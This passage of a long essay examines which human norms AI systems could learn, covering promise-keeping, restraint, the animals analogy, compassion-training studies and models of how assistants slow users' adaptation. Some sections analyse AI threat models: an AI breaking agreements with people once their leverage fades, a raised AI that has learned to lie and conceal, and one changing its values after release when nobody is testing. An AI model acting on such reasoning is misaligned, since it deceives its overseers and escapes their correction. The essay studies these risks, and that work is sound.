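| Fair division | Yes, but people disagree about the rule | Weakens | One rule decides millions of cases | Several rules often fit |
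| Keeping promises | Yes | Weakens when breaking them pays | Copies and successors must keep them too | Yes, if the promise is explicit |
| Asking before acting on others | Yes | Weakens | Questions become a burden | Yes |
| Restraint | Yes | Weakens | Matters much more | Hard to tell from inability |
| Repairing a wrong | Yes | Weakens | One fault can harm hundreds | Yes, if the repair costs something |
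| Arguing about and revising norms | Mostly | Becomes easier | One system could dominate the argument | Yes |
| Favouritism | Within families, rarely in public office | Grows | One bias affects everybody | Only over many cases |
| Hypocrisy | No | Grows | Hard for users to detect | Only by comparing words with deeds |
| Cruelty to outsiders | By some insiders, not by the outsiders | Grows | Far more harmful | Yes |

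Nothing on the list passes every test without some adjustment. Asking first, for example, has to become selective. Suppose an assistant program takes 500 small actions a day that affect other people, and each question takes someone 20 seconds to answer. Asking every time would use up nearly three hours of those people's time. A sensible rule is to ask when

chance that the person would object × harm if they do > cost of asking

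If an unwanted action wastes ten minutes of someone's time and there is a 5% chance that they would object, acting without asking wastes 30 seconds on average, so a 20-second question is worthwhile. With a 1% chance, the average loss is 6 seconds and the question is a nuisance. But the system makes these estimates itself and could be wrong, so it should probably ask anyway before doing anything that nobody can undo. The answer may not settle what the system should do. Rini describes a pianist with gangrene who says, while feverish, that she would rather die than lose her hand. A robot surgeon would have to understand why a pianist might mean that.

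Promises are easier to learn, because people usually say what they are promising and others can see whether they do it. It is harder to work out who has made the promise. If a model promises a resident in March to remind her of her sister's birthday, and the developer replaces the model in June, the promise is worth little unless the new model inherits it.

People agree more on the word "fair" than on the rule for dividing things fairly. Suppose a robot has an hour to help two residents, one of whom needs four times as much help as the other. Equal shares would give each resident 30 minutes, while shares in proportion to need would give them 48 and 12. On a day when both need the same amount of help, both rules give each resident 30 minutes, so a system that had watched the staff only on such days couldn't tell which rule they followed.

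Restraint is hardest to learn from examples. A carer who doesn't read the residents' letters may be respecting their privacy or may just be busy. A machine could read every letter in the building in seconds, and the carer's behaviour gives little evidence of what a decent person would do with that ability.

One person's mistake usually harms a few people, but a fault in an AI system that affects one conversation in 10,000 would harm 500 people over 5 million conversations. Apologizing to whoever complains is then a small part of the repair, which also requires finding the other people harmed and correcting the fault in every copy of the system.

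Arguing about norms is also worth learning because people use it to correct norms. Rini gives the example of a cultural heritage that values men above women without plausible justification. People can remove that inconsistency by reflecting on it, but a machine that had learned only to comply with norms could not help them.

Conduct that few would want copied can still pass some of the tests. Cruelty to outsiders is easy to observe, and a group may punish members who refuse to join in, so a system that learns norms from sanctions would readily pick it up. Cruelty fails once the outsiders' views count too. Whether favouritism is acceptable depends on the role. Most people approve of a mother who puts her own child first, but not of a headteacher who does so when allocating school places. An AI that serves the public is usually in the headteacher's position. When people break a rule they endorse,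 the rule is sometimes still worth learning, as with the hand-washing rule that Dutch care staff endorsed and mostly broke.

### Learning what not to do

Several items on the list are mainly limits on what one may do to others. Rohin Shah has proposed that AI systems learn such limits instead of values. In the Alignment Newsletter's *Cooperative IRL as a definition of human-AI group rationality*, Shah starts from the premise that general progress in AI will teach systems what to do. Safety researchers could then concentrate on preventing systems from ever doing anything catastrophic. People would stay in control and use AI to improve their decisions and technology.

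Shah is optimistic mainly because people learn norms well, whereas nobody has a reliable way to work out what a person ultimately values. Societies also already prevent human catastrophes through shared norms that everyone has to follow. One possible starting point is research on ad hoc teamwork, in which an agent has to fit into a team it hasn't coordinated with beforehand.

It matters how the system represents a norm. In NormGym's formula, breaking a norm has a price, λ. If λ is 20, the robot will cross in front of the television whenever that gains it more than 20 points. A more capable robot will find more ways to gain 20 points, so it will break the norm more often even though λ hasn't changed. Shah's proposal seems to need a limit instead:

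choose the action a that maximises R_task(a), among the actions that the norms permit

A limit applies however much could be gained by crossing it, even in cases where it should be crossed. A robot that may never enter a resident's room uninvited will wait outside even if the resident's bed is on fire. People handle such cases with unwritten exceptions, so the robot has to learn those too. It also has to learn that doing nothing can be wrong, for example when it has stopped in front of a fire exit.

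Shah acknowledges that following norms is a weaker standard than learning what people value, and that this has drawbacks. The most important is that powerful AI will speed up technological change, which may require new norms, and a system that only follows norms may be unable to create or adapt to them. Existing norms are also suited to human levels of skill. For example, norms generally allow people to say whatever others find interesting, which does little harm while nobody is very good at it. A machine that could hold almost anyone's attention all day could do harm without breaking any norm.

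The proposal seems right for most systems in use today, which people can still correct when a norm turns out to be missing, but it would be less reassuring for a system that nobody could correct. The proposal's claim that norms are easier to learn also rests on human ability, and the best model in NormGym passed only 55% of the tests.

### Norms among rough equals

The most serious objection to teaching machines human norms is that these norms developed among people who could punish one another. Even the strongest person is vulnerable when asleep or when others act together. If an AI becomes far more powerful than people, it may learn their norms without having their reasons to comply.

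Suppose an AI could gain 10 units by breaking an agreement with people, who would then never work with it again. It values a gain at 90% of the same gain one period earlier. If human cooperation brings it 5 units a period, it would lose 45 units by breaking the agreement (5 × 0.9 + 5 × 0.81 and so on), so it keeps the agreement. Once machines can do most of the work, cooperation might bring only 1 unit a period. The loss would then be 9 units, less than the 10 it would gain, so it would break the agreement.

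*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) argues more generally that a relationship benefiting both people and AI lasts only while people are better off than they were before AI. This requires either that people have enough leverage over the AI or that the AI is sufficiently aligned with them. People's leverage comes from what they supply and from the losses they can impose if bargaining fails, and it becomes insufficient as AI grows more capable. The relationship then depends on alignment, which lasts only as long as somebody reliably sanctions misaligned variants of the AI.

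The claim that alignment needs sanctions is the easiest to dispute, because an AI that really held a value would act on it without them. But developers keep producing new versions, and training could go wrong in any of them, so somebody still has to find and remove the bad ones. This is a good reason to set up ways to do this while people still can, perhaps with help from AI systems that are already trustworthy.

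A powerful AI might also have selfish reasons for moderation. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) compares it to governments that take from much weaker subjects, and quotes Montesquieu's remark that anyone with power "is apt to abuse it". But even an AI too strong for anyone to punish may take only part of what people produce, because they produce less as it takes more. Suppose people would produce 100 units if they kept everything, and one unit less for each percentage point taken. An AI that took 90% would get 9 units, while one that took half would get 25. This supports the paper's conclusion that "power + misalignment = doom" is incomplete. However, people in this example are left with a quarter of what they would have had, and this reason for moderation applies only if the AI wants what they produce. The paper's bleakest case is an AI with no long-term stake in humanity's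 future, which would have much less reason to hold back.

People have particular norms for relationships of unequal power, and these may be better models for an AI than the norms between neighbours. A guardian must not spend a child's inheritance, and a surgeon must not do more to a sleeping patient than the patient agreed to. A presidential column from the Association for Psychological Science describes care as central to being human, and notes that teachers and therapists have to balance guidance with autonomy. These norms fit an AI that knows more than its users. However, courts and professional bodies hold guardians and surgeons to account, so these examples don't show that people with power behave well without that oversight.

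### The example people set with animals

People already have far more power than other animals, and use it mostly for their own benefit. Some writers fear that AI will learn from this. Their argument has four premises:

1. AI systems learn how to treat others from what people do and write.
2. People harm animals for their own benefit, and justify it by saying that animals are less intelligent.
3. An AI that had learned this rule and was much more intelligent than people would apply it to them.
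4. If people treated animals better, AI systems would learn a better rule.

If all four are true, people have a selfish reason to treat animals and other weaker beings well.

The argument's defenders are right that the usual excuse for how people treat animals, that animals are less intelligent, is dangerous. Someone who says a pig's suffering matters little for that reason has no obvious reply to an AI that takes the same view of people. For an AI that learned from human conduct as a whole, animal farming would also be one of the largest examples of how the strong treat the weak. *Speciesism in AI* (Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) cites figures of more than 70 billion farmed land animals and over 100 billion farmed fish killed each year.

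Some people would align AI with all sentient life. The Los Angeles Times' *The real AI nightmare* (2024) makes this case and quotes the philosopher Peter Singer, who thinks a superintelligence's goals matter more than whether it is aligned with humans. Singer hopes that a benevolent superintelligence would produce a better world even if people didn't control it. The article accepts that such an AI might abolish zoos, ban animal testing or destroy ecosystems to reduce the suffering of wild animals. To be safe for people, an AI would therefore need restraint and the habit of asking people before it acts, as well as compassion.

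Futurism's *Future AI Could Take Revenge for How We Treat It Now* reports a different worry, the ethicist Nicholas Agar's warning that sentient machines might take revenge for how people treat today's machines. That would require an AI to identify with its predecessors and resent their treatment, whereas the argument about animals requires only that it learn a rule.

### What models have learned about animals

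There is good evidence that models learn people's attitudes to animals. Jotautaitė and colleagues asked four models to continue phrases about killing, processing or eating an animal. The models went along with it 59% of the time on average when the animal was a pig, cow or chicken, but refused 95% of the time when it was a cat, dog or dolphin. This difference closely matches Western custom and is hard to explain any other way.

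The researchers also gave 17 models 1,003 statements, such as praise for a pigskin jacket. The models classified 86% of them as speciesist, which means discriminating by species, but judged only 34% morally wrong. They condemned fur (49%) more often than meat (28%). The researchers treat the 34% figure as a moral failing. Many people would say the models answered correctly, so the result is better evidence of what models have absorbed than of an error.

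It is less clear which rule the models have learned. "Humans come first" and "the more intelligent come first" both favour a person over a pig, but they give opposite answers about a person and a superintelligent machine. Either rule would explain why seven models, given a choice between two sinking boats, nearly always saved one human rather than as many as 100 dogs or pigs. The models did so more consistently than adults, who did so more than children.

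Another set of dilemmas distinguishes the two rules. A human and a chimpanzee are both dying, there is only enough medicine for one, and each is described as having high or low cognitive capacity. American participants favoured the human in every case. When the two had equal capacity, none of the seven models favoured either. When the chimpanzee had the higher capacity, five models favoured the chimpanzee and two had no preference.

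This is the most worrying evidence for the argument, because these models seem to give more weight to intelligence than people do. People's prejudice in favour of humans would protect them if an AI copied it exactly, but training that removed the prejudice and kept the respect for intelligence could leave people worse off. If an AI learns anything from how people treat animals, it should be that a less capable being has just as strong a claim not to be harmed.

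The result calls for some caution, though. Jotautaitė and colleagues note that the descriptions drew attention to cognitive capacity, and that the models might have favoured any attribute that stood out. Choosing whom to save is also very different from choosing whom to exploit. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may answer differently.

### Does learning what people do make an AI care?

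Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superintelligent AI to be disastrous, would reject the premise that an AI learns good values from good examples. In *Can't we just train it to act like a human?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that an AI doesn't become drunk by imitating a drunk person. On this view, a model can learn exactly how kind people behave without becoming kind. If so, how people treat animals makes little difference to what an AI will want.

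*Humans tend to get kinder as they get smarter or wiser* also argues against Singer's hope. It accepts that some people become kinder as they learn and reflect, but regards this as a fact about humans. An AI whose only goal was to make titanium cubes would use greater intelligence to make more cubes. It wouldn't replace that goal with friendship or justice, because doing so would produce fewer cubes.

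The drunkenness example is effective but a little misleading. An actor who plays a drunk is sober, but an actor who plays a waiter all evening does bring people their food. If we care about conduct, a reliable imitation of kindness is worth a great deal. The difference between imitated and real kindness matters once the system meets a situation its examples didn't cover, or has the chance to stop imitating. Experiments that trained models on stories about well-behaved AIs or on bad advice suggest that training can shift a model's conduct well beyond the examples, often in directions people recognise as good or bad. Those models are much weaker than the AI Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind, so the results count against their view but don't refute it.

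Two studies of animal compassion test more directly whether a lesson generalises. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on a few thousand machine-written documents that presented concern for animals as part of competent decision-making. It scored 77% on 26 questions about farming, wildlife and similar matters, while a model trained on compassionate answers to questions about animals scored 40%. The documents had an advantage in this comparison because they contained about 27 times as much relevant text.

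The documents never mentioned humans, but the model still showed more compassion towards people than a control model trained on documents about urban density. A difference that large would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.007), and it remained after further training. This supports the hope that concern for weaker beings is a general trait rather than a separate rule for each species. But the test of compassion towards people had only 15 questions. Another language model marked the main test of animal compassion, and nobody has yet checked its marks against those of human experts. Test answers also don't show what a model would do if it had power over somebody.

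The gain for animals was fragile. After 5,000 ordinary training examples, the model trained on documents had fallen to 52.2% and the comparison model had risen to 51.7%. Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Helpfulness Hurts*, found that the kind of training matters. They took a model with similar compassion training and trained it further on either general requests for help or coding problems:

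| Further training | Score on English questions about animals |
|---|---|
| None | 60.2% |
| General helpfulness | 35.7% |
| Coding | 65.2% |

Seawell and colleagues found the same pattern in the other languages they tested, although all the further training was in English. They conclude that helpfulness training actively erodes compassion. Part of the drop may reflect style, since answers earn credit on the test for mentioning considerations such as an animal's capacity for pain, and a model that learns to give short, direct answers will mention fewer of them. Either way, a developer can't assume that a value will survive later, unrelated training.

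These results make the last premise, that better treatment of animals would teach AI a better rule, the weakest of the four. Changing how people treat billions of animals would alter the written record only slowly, and centuries of older text would remain, whereas a few thousand documents had a large effect, at least for a while. Brazilek and Tidmarsh also found that documents describing AI assistants as compassionate worked better than documents that promoted animal welfare without mentioning AI. If this holds for larger models, what people write about how AIs treat animals may matter more than how people themselves treat animals.

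The argument therefore gives developers a fairly good reason to teach AI systems concern for less capable beings, but everyone else only a weak reason to change their own conduct. Animals can suffer, which is a much better reason for people to treat them well and would remain one even if nobody ever built a powerful AI.

### Parents and children

Another objection to the comparison with animals is that people create AI, whereas animals didn't create people. A reply in the discussion of *The animals and humans analogy for AI risk* is that people won't create a dangerous AI in the relevant sense, because they don't write it the way they write ordinary software. Developers choose the training data and the rewards, so they have much more influence over AI than any animal had over us, but they don't choose each resulting value.

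Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Will AI treat us as its “parents”?* against some people's hope that an AI would look after humans as its parents. They say such care has particular evolutionary causes, which are unlikely to apply to an AI. Almost all mammals and birds look after their young, but the young look after their parents in only a few species. This tends to happen where grown offspring stay with the family and help raise their relatives. In humans, grandparents could pass on knowledge and mind children, so people who kept their parents alive left more descendants.

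An AI could still learn about filial duty from the many people who have written about it. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that it would probably end up caring about something related but different, much as evolution selected people for having descendants but produced people who care about many other things instead. An AI might then protect its creators by keeping them alive against their will. Yudkowsky and Soares may be too confident that the result would be this strange, but the example shows why "care for people" is a poor goal unless it includes respect for what people want.

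The same doubts apply to proposals to raise an AI like a child. Parents succeed partly because children are born disposed to respond to praise, disapproval and affection. Yudkowsky and Soares point to the Soviet attempt to produce a selfless New Soviet Man, which failed because human nature wasn't malleable enough. A network with a different design might respond to the same upbringing in ways no child would.

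Good behaviour during an AI's upbringing would also be hard to interpret. *The challenges of bringing up AIs* lists four possibilities: it may have become friendly, it may have learned to lie and conceal, it may behave differently once it leaves the training environment, or it may have learned the wrong categories, such as a mistaken idea of what counts as suffering. Parents face milder versions of these problems, but they share so much with their children that they can usually guess what a child has understood.

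An AI system can learn bad conduct when its developers are careless about whom it learns from. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from the people who talked to it on Twitter in 2016. Rini recounts that it was praising Hitler within hours and that Microsoft shut it down.

Parts of the comparison with parenting are still useful. Parents give children more freedom as they prove reliable, and they explain their rules. Explaining rules also helped in Anthropic's experiments on Claude. The APS column says that the best students challenge their mentors, so an upbringing that produced only obedience would have failed in one respect. But a child stays weaker than its parents for many years, which gives the parents time to notice and correct mistakes. The developers of a rapidly improving AI may have much less time.

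### Values with suspect origins

Some sincerely held human values might not be worth teaching to a machine. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, discuss arguments that a value is unjustified because evolution would have given it to us whether or not it was correct. They compare discovering this to learning that someone gave you a pill that makes people believe baobab trees are native to Australia. The belief could still be true by coincidence, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it.

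A debunking argument removes support for a value without showing that the value is wrong. Suppose someone starts with even odds on a moral claim and has a strong intuition in its favour. If the intuition is nine times as likely when the claim is true as when it is false, the probability of the claim rises to 90%. If evolution would have produced the same intuition either way, the intuition is not evidence and the probability returns to 50%.

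Philosophers have used such arguments against selfishness, the wish for retribution and the belief that humans matter more than other animals. The arguments also clearly apply to favouritism towards one's own group, since it helped our ancestors survive. If an AI is supposed to serve people's considered preferences, these arguments could affect what it should do, because people might give up some of their values after learning where they came from.

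The same reasoning also threatens fairness, promise-keeping and making sacrifices to help others, because cooperation helped our ancestors survive too. Some philosophers conclude that evolution undermines every moral belief. Dale and Saad consider such sweeping arguments the least plausible, but if one of them were sound, there might be no values left with which to align an AI. Narrower arguments need a way to tell which values they undermine. The tests above offer a partial answer, because people who are treated fairly have reason to endorse that treatment and people who are treated cruelly do not, whatever the origin of either behaviour.

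An AI might also apply these arguments badly. Dale and Saad imagine one that has correctly learned to reject prejudice against other species because that prejudice stems from tribal instincts. It might then also reject the special importance of friends and family, which has similar roots. Hiding the arguments from the AI would probably fail, because a capable system with internet access would find them or work them out. It might notice the gap and infer that someone had removed the arguments because they were good. An AI that first encountered these arguments after its release could change its values when nobody was testing it.

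Dale and Saad prefer a "parliamentary approach", which draws on the idea of a moral parliament where moral views share influence according to their credibility. A debunking argument would then reduce a value's influence without removing it. For example, if doubts about partiality cut its share of the votes from 40% to 25%, the AI would still give some weight to a user's wish to put a sick friend ahead of a stranger. But somebody would have to set the shares, and their judgement would have the same evolutionary origins as everyone else's.

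## Whether norms change faster than AI systems learn them

People can choose which conduct AI systems should learn, but they might also improve their norms before the systems learn the present ones. If they are too slow, the systems might still keep up as norms change later. Both possibilities depend on how fast opinions change, how old a model's training text is and how quickly the model can learn something new after training.

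### How fast opinions change

People's memories are a poor guide to how norms have changed. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) describes an "illusion of moral decline", in which people consistently think others are less kind and honest today than in the past. Repeated surveys show little change in how moral people judge their contemporaries to be. The best evidence therefore comes from pollsters who have asked the same question for decades.

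Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026) reports that the share of American adults in favour of legal same-sex marriage rose from 27% in 1996 to 71% in 2022, an average of about 1.7 percentage points a year. An earlier Gallup report shows support at 42% in 2004, reaching a majority for the first time in 2011 and 61% in 2016.

Opinion can also reverse, and fall faster than it rose. Republicans' support for same-sex marriage fell from 55% in 2022 to 37% in May 2026, an average of 4.5 points a year. The share of Republicans who consider gay or lesbian relations morally acceptable fell by 21 points over the same period, to about its level between 2005 and 2014. Part of this could reflect changes in who calls themselves a Republican, but independents' support for same-sex marriage also fell, by six points, while Democrats' stayed at 87%.

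These polls measure people's own views, not what they expect of each other. A norm can stay in place while opinion changes, then change quickly once people discover how many others share their view.

### When a minority overturns a convention

Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, tested how large a minority has to be to change what a group does. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Research Finds Tipping Point for Large-Scale Social Change*, ten groups of 20 people earned money by agreeing on what to call something. Once a group had settled on a name, confederates of the researchers began to push a different one. The researchers varied the share of confederates from group to group.

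*Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024) reports that hardly anyone switched to the new name in groups where confederates made up less than 25%. In groups with at least that share, 72% switched.

A calculation shows why there is a threshold. Suppose everyone uses whichever name they heard from most of their last five partners, except for a committed quarter of the group who always use the new name. By chance, about 10% of the others will have heard the new name from at least three of their last five partners, so they switch. This makes the new name more common, so about 20% of the others use it after five more meetings, then 32%, then 48%, and soon nearly all of them. If only a tenth of the group is committed, the process stalls with about 1% of the others converted.

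Longer memories make a convention harder to overturn. Suppose a quarter of the population is committed to a new name and everyone else goes by their last 25 partners. Only about three in a thousand of the others will, by chance, have heard the new name from most of their partners, and the minority will fail to overturn the convention. In a simulation with 10,000 agents, *Opinion response functions are key to understanding tipping of social conventions* (2024) found that the minority had to reach about 31% of the population at that memory length. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) reports that the threshold is typically 20–30% and depends on who meets whom as well as on memory.

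The 25% figure does not carry over to moral norms. Support for same-sex marriage was already above 25% in 1996 but took another 15 years to reach a majority. Unlike the confederates in the experiment, most supporters in 1996 were not campaigning at every opportunity. The players also had no reason to care which name won, and they earned money by matching their partners, while an opponent of same-sex marriage gained nothing comparable by changing sides. The experiment does show that a convention can look completely stable until shortly before it collapses, so a system that learns from past behaviour would get little warning.

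### How old a model's values are

Leading developers now release new models several times a year, but each new model also trains on old text. If people write 25% more each year than the year before, a fifth of everything written up to a given date comes from the last year, and half is more than three years old. A model's cut-off is the date at which its training text ends. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) points out that the stated and effective cut-offs of modern models differ.

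Suppose a model's training text ends nine months before its release and people then use the model for a year. During that year, its newest text is between 9 and 21 months old. Support for same-sex marriage would have moved by 1 to 3 points since the cut-off at the long-run American rate, or by 3 to 8 points at the recent Republican rate. A model that gave equal weight to all its training text would be further behind. At the growth rate above, that text would be about four and a half years old on average at the cut-off, which adds nearly 8 points at the long-run rate.

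A good predictor needn't weight all text equally, however, because it can use clues about when a text was written, just as it uses clues about who wrote it. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which introduces models trained on Polish text from before 1918, mentions work that explicitly builds dates into a model so that users can ask about a particular time. Even then, the model has to infer that its user is living after all its training text was written.

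Reversals in opinion complicate this further. A model that had perfectly learned Republican opinion up to 2022 would now be wrong about whether most Republicans consider gay relations morally acceptable. A model whose knowledge ended in 2014 would be closer to their present views, though only by coincidence.

On these figures, AI systems will learn most present norms before people finish improving them. Opinion on same-sex marriage took a generation to change, and developers will have trained several generations of models before the next change that large is complete. Text may change somewhat earlier than opinion, since campaigners write more than people who haven't thought about the issue, but it also includes what their opponents wrote. It therefore matters a great deal whether models can still change after they have learned a norm.

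Developers can update a model faster through post-training than by waiting for new text to accumulate, but later training can weaken the change, as it did with compassion for animals. They also have to notice that a norm has changed and decide that the model should change too.

Within a conversation, a model can adapt in minutes. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024) describes groups of language models that each settled on a shared name and then met a committed minority using a different one. Above a critical size, the minority converted the whole group, much as in the experiment with people. The minority had to be larger to overturn names that the models were biased towards from the start. In groups running on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, this bias was so strong that the group abandoned the less favoured name without any committed agents.

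A model can pick up a new convention quickly and still drift back towards what its training favours. It can also adapt quickly without keeping up with society. GPT-5's changes of position after debates with another model, for example, don't show whether people had changed their minds. An assistant that adopts whatever its latest user says may end up further from the norms of the wider community.

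### Models that stop in 1913 or 1930

The extreme case of a model whose values are fixed at a date is one trained only on old text. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a 13-billion-parameter model trained only on English text published before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and court cases.

Yakura and colleagues compared Talkie with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. They turned old survey questions into unfinished sentences about twelve practices, such as a married woman taking a paid job when her husband can support her, and had each model complete each sentence 25 times. The two models' completions took opposite sides on ten of the twelve practices. One of Talkie's completions called marriage between people of different races "unsuccessful, because differences of race are hostile to harmony in marriage".

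The researchers chose contested questions, some from a list of those on which American opinion had moved furthest, so ten out of twelve overstates how much norms have changed in general. The comparison also mixes the effect of old text with other differences between the models. GPT-5.5 often declined to take a side, so the researchers had to restrict it to two answers. That reluctance more likely comes from its developer than from modern text. A fairer test would use the second model in talkie-lm's *talkie 13b* release, which has the same design and training budget as the first and is intended for comparing old and modern training.

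Old text is not a reliable record of what most people thought, either. Eight of the sentences came from Gallup questions first asked between 1936 and 1969, and talkie's answers matched the majority view on only five. Opinion may have changed between 1930 and the first polls, but the people who wrote for publication were also unusual. A model can therefore be both out of date and unrepresentative, and training on more recent text would fix only the first problem.

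Large gaps between a model's norms and current ones are easy to notice. People who talked to talkie often asked it about women, immigrants and racial and sexual minorities, apparently because they expected its views on these subjects to differ from their own. Nobody would mistake talkie for a guide to current norms, but users have much less reason to suspect a model whose norms are three years old.

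It is also surprisingly hard to keep modern influences out of a model trained on old text. Luo and colleagues report that talkie could name the American president of 1936, so its training data must have included some later text. They also warn that ordinary post-training brings in modern language and assumptions, because the example answers come from present-day people or models. For their own model, whose training text stops in 1913, they built the answers almost entirely from words in old documents. This leakage is a nuisance for historians but mildly encouraging for anyone who wants models to keep up with changing norms, because it suggests that a fairly small amount of later training can introduce new attitudes.

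*ProgressGym* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses historical text to test whether an AI can follow values as they change. The researchers further trained two sizes of Llama 3 on text from each of nine centuries, from the 13th to the 21st, producing 18 models that stand in for people of each century. The AI under test questions these models one century at a time and has to adjust its own values to match. The researchers score the match on 19 dimensions of morality and world view.

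This is a sensible way to measure how well AI follows changing norms, but it can't show whether AI follows them fast enough, because each step covers a century and Republican opinion reversed in four years. The models standing in for past centuries are also more modern than they seem, because Llama 3 was trained on modern text before any text from the 13th century.

### How far an assistant and its user would trail

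The comparison so far treats people and AI separately, but someone who consults an assistant every day may also change more slowly because of it. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, analyse this with a mathematical model from Google DeepMind. They represent values as positions in a space. For one dimension, E is the position that best suits current circumstances, V is the user's position, and M is the assistant's estimate of the user's position. At each time step:

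change in V = w(E − V) + α(M − V)

change in M = λ(V − M)

Experience moves the user a fraction w of the way towards E. The assistant also pulls the user a fraction α of the way towards M. Meanwhile, the assistant moves its estimate a fraction λ of the way towards V. In the full simulations, 1,000 users, each with 60 dimensions of values, also influence one another, but this doesn't affect the average user's path if everyone faces the same circumstances.

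Suppose circumstances drift steadily, so that E moves by v at every step. Eventually the user and the assistant move at the same speed, each some way behind. The distances follow in three steps:

1. The assistant moves by λ(V − M), which must equal v. It therefore trails the user by v/λ.
2. The assistant's pull holds the user back by α times that distance, or αv/λ. To move forward by v all the same, the user must gain v + αv/λ from experience. Since experience contributes w(E − V), the user trails circumstances by v(α + λ)/(λw).
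3. Adding the two distances shows that the assistant trails circumstances by v(α + λ + w)/(λw).

The researchers' default values are α = 0.1, λ = 0.1 and w = 0.05. The table compares them with a slower assistant and with a user who has none. A lag of 40 means that someone's values suit the circumstances of 40 steps ago:

| | No assistant | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| User behind circumstances | 20 | 40 | 220 |
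| Assistant behind circumstances | – | 50 | 320 |
| Assistant behind user | – | 10 | 100 |

With the default values, the assistant stays fairly close to its user, 10 steps away, but doubles the user's own lag by adding 20 steps. A user who judged the assistant only by how well it agreed with them would miss this added lag. The distance between user and assistant doesn't depend on α, so it doesn't show how strongly the assistant is holding the user back.

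The model has no fixed step length. If a step is a month, and values drift at the rate at which American support for same-sex marriage rose, a user lags by about 3 points without an assistant, about 6 with the default assistant and about 31 with the slow one. If a step is a week, these figures are roughly a quarter as large. The parameters are simulation settings rather than measurements, so the pattern is more useful than the figures. An assistant multiplies its user's lag by 1 + α/λ, so it adds little lag if it learns about the user much faster than it influences them, and a great deal if it learns much more slowly.

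Making the assistant learn faster would reduce the lag, but it could also lead the assistant to mistake a bad mood for a change of values. If λ were 1, the assistant would adopt the user's latest position at every step, and the user would trail by only 22 steps. But if what the user says at each step varies randomly around what they really value, an assistant with λ = 1 passes on all of that variation. One with λ = 0.1 averages most of it out, leaving about 23% (measured by the standard deviation), and one with λ = 0.01 leaves 7%. Tomašev and colleagues likewise warn that rapid updating could make the system swing back and forth.

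### After a sudden change

Norms can also change abruptly, for instance when a new technology or a crisis alters what works. In the model, E then jumps while the user and the assistant stay at the old position. At first the two still agree, so the assistant doesn't hold the user back. As the user starts to adapt, the assistant's estimate falls behind and begins to pull the user back.

After this first phase, the distance still to go shrinks by a roughly constant fraction r at each step, where r is the smaller solution of

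r² − (α + λ + w)r + λw = 0

With the default values, r is about 2.2%, compared with 0.3% for the slow assistant and 5% without an assistant. A user therefore completes 90% of the change in about 46 steps without an assistant, about 98 with the default assistant, and about 608 with the slow one. The simulations show the same pattern, with recovery times rising sharply when α was above 0.25 and λ below 0.1.

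Tomašev and colleagues prove that a population following their equations always recovers from a single shock. They therefore overstate the result of one simulation when they describe a population with α = 0.5 as trapped in a persistent state of maladaptation after a large shock. The simulation ended 120 steps after the shock. By the equations above, more than a third of the distance would have remained at that point, and it would still have been shrinking. But a slow recovery may be as bad as none if another shock arrives before it is complete.

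They also simulated an assistant that reduces its influence whenever its user is far from E. This helped the user adapt, but the assistant's estimate stayed near the old position, so the user slipped back once the influence returned. Raising λ at the same time largely solved the problem. A real assistant can't observe E, though, and would have to rely on indirect signs that its user had fallen behind, such as advice that used to work now getting the user into trouble.

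### Do circumstances fix the best values?

The model assumes that circumstances favour one position at any time, and that people do better the closer they are to it. This is plausible for some norms, such as hand-washing in an epidemic, where a community that adopts it late will have more illness. It is less plausible for a naming convention, where either name works equally well. Tomašev and colleagues also analyse a version in which people's own values move E. In that version, the assistants slow both the change in norms and people's adaptation to it.

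Moral disagreement fits the assumption worst. Since 2022 Republicans have moved sharply against same-sex marriage, while Democrats' views haven't changed. The model could represent this by giving each group its own E, but both groups would then count as well adapted, and the model couldn't show which is right. An opponent of slavery in a slave-owning society would count as badly adapted. The researchers accept that the model can't distinguish beneficial changes from harmful ones, and that attachment to older values could protect people when, for example, a society starts to abandon human rights.

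The assistant trails its user by v/λ whenever the user's values move steadily and the assistant averages over the past, whether or not there is any best position. The model therefore gives fairly solid support for the claim that an assistant can keep up with its user if it updates quickly compared with how fast the user changes. The claim that assistants make people trail behind the right values is much less secure, because it assumes that a best position exists.

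The simulations also keep the same people throughout. Over the 26 years in which support for same-sex marriage rose, many older Americans died and younger ones reached adulthood, which can change public opinion even if nobody changes their mind. Assistants have no history for new users, so this kind of change could continue at its usual speed even if assistants slowed changes in the views of every user with a history.

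### Which way would an assistant pull?

The other doubtful assumption is that the assistant pulls users towards their own past. Tomašev and colleagues cite good evidence that AI can influence people. Writing with an opinionated language model shifted people's views on policy, and short conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average for at least two months. But in these studies the AI moved people towards the position it argued for. The conspiracy study is even evidence against the assumption, since people moved away from their earlier beliefs.

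An assistant could hold someone to their past preferences more subtly, by continuing to recommend what they once liked. This seems likely for a system that learns mainly from a user's history, but less likely for one whose developer updates it centrally, because such an assistant may learn of a new norm before its user does. If M moved to the new position immediately after a sudden change, the assistant's influence would speed up the user's learning instead of delaying it, as an out-of-date assistant does. The user would then complete 90% of the change in about 15 steps, compared with 46 without an assistant.

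Values set centrally by a developer do harm if nobody updates them. Tomašev and colleagues consider an assistant whose estimate is also pulled towards a fixed set of values written by the developer. If this pull is as strong as the assistant's tendency to learn from the user, and the other parameters stay at their defaults, users' values change at only half the speed of circumstances. Their lag then grows as long as circumstances keep changing, instead of settling at 40 steps. Developers do revise such documents, so the real lag would depend on how often they do so and whether they notice what has changed.

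## When AI influences the norms it learns from

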